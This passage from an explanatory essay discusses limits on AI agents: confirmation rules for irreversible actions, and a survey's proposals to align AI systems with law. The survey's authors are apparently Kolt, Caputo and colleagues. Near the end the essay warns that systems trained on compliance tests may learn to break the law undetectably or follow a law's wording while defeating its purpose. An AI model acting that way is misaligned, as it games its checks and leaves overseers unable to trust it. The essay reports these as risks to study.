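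A rule that a model learns from examples may therefore change in a new setting. A separate program could enforce the rule more reliably by blocking every unconfirmed action labelled irreversible, whatever the tool is called. But it would also block a purchase that the user had already said needed no confirmation, which would make the rule over-inclusive in Schauer's sense. Somebody also has to assign the labels. The researchers class sending an email as irreversible, because people will have read it, and moving a meeting as correctable, although it might not be for someone who has already bought a train ticket to the meeting.

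### Law as a source of limits

If designers cannot avoid relying on someone's values, they might take them from the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on this idea and describes three ways of using law. One co-author, Cuéllar, wrote the California decision on the gas leak. A designer can train a system to obey the laws that would apply to a person doing the same thing, so that a coding agent building a website would respect copyright. A system can also use lawyers' methods, such as comparing a new case with earlier ones, to interpret a vague instruction like "respect privacy". Or a designer can model a system's role on a legal relationship such as employment, in which an employee must stay within the authority the employer has given and ask when instructions are unclear.

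Their main argument for law is that the public has some say in it. Legislatures debate laws in the open, and courts have to give reasons for their decisions. Companies, by contrast, write most of the principles that AI systems now follow, with little public input. An early version of the principles for Anthropic's model Claude drew on both the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Law is also much more detailed than these documents, because courts have had to apply it to real disputes.

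Kolt and colleagues present legal compliance as a minimum, since the law leaves out much that matters. That minimum can be low. In one plan from the negligence experiment, a user is afraid to go outside after watching lightning strike a neighbour's tree, which is now leaning toward the neighbour's land. Negligence law generally imposes no duty to warn or rescue a neighbour, so an agent that did only what it required could let the tree fall without phoning them.

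The law can also be too strict. Legislators write many laws expecting people to break them occasionally and the police to overlook it. A self-driving car that never exceeded the speed limit would keep to it even while taking a dying passenger to hospital. Other laws are unjust. Kolt and colleagues say a well-designed system clearly should refuse to carry out laws that support slavery or genocide, but they find it harder to say what it should do about a tax that mainly harms a minority with little political power. They suggest international human rights law as one guide. A system that chose which laws to obey would again raise the question of whose values it should follow, and might weaken the rule of law.

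Some limits come from differences between machines and people. Lawmakers did not have billions of AI agents in mind, and an action that is harmless when one trader takes it may disrupt a market when a million agents take it. A system might also follow the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. If developers train systems to score well on tests of legal compliance, the systems may learn to break the law in ways the tests do not detect. Kolt and colleagues propose teaching systems to interpret laws by their purpose, as many judges do, but acknowledge that current systems are not reliable enough at legal reasoning.

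A designer who wants an agent to follow the law must still choose which law. Kolt and colleagues list candidates including the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers are located, and where its developer or user lives. The designer must also decide which branches of law the agent should follow and whether it should interpret them by their wording or their purpose.

Kolt and colleagues warn that as AI systems help to draft legislation and decide cases, they could begin to shape the rules that are supposed to limit them. A model trained on today's laws would learn the judgments of the people who made them, but a later model would learn partly from earlier models if they had helped to write the laws it was trained on. The public process that made the law worth copying would then have less influence on what the model learned.
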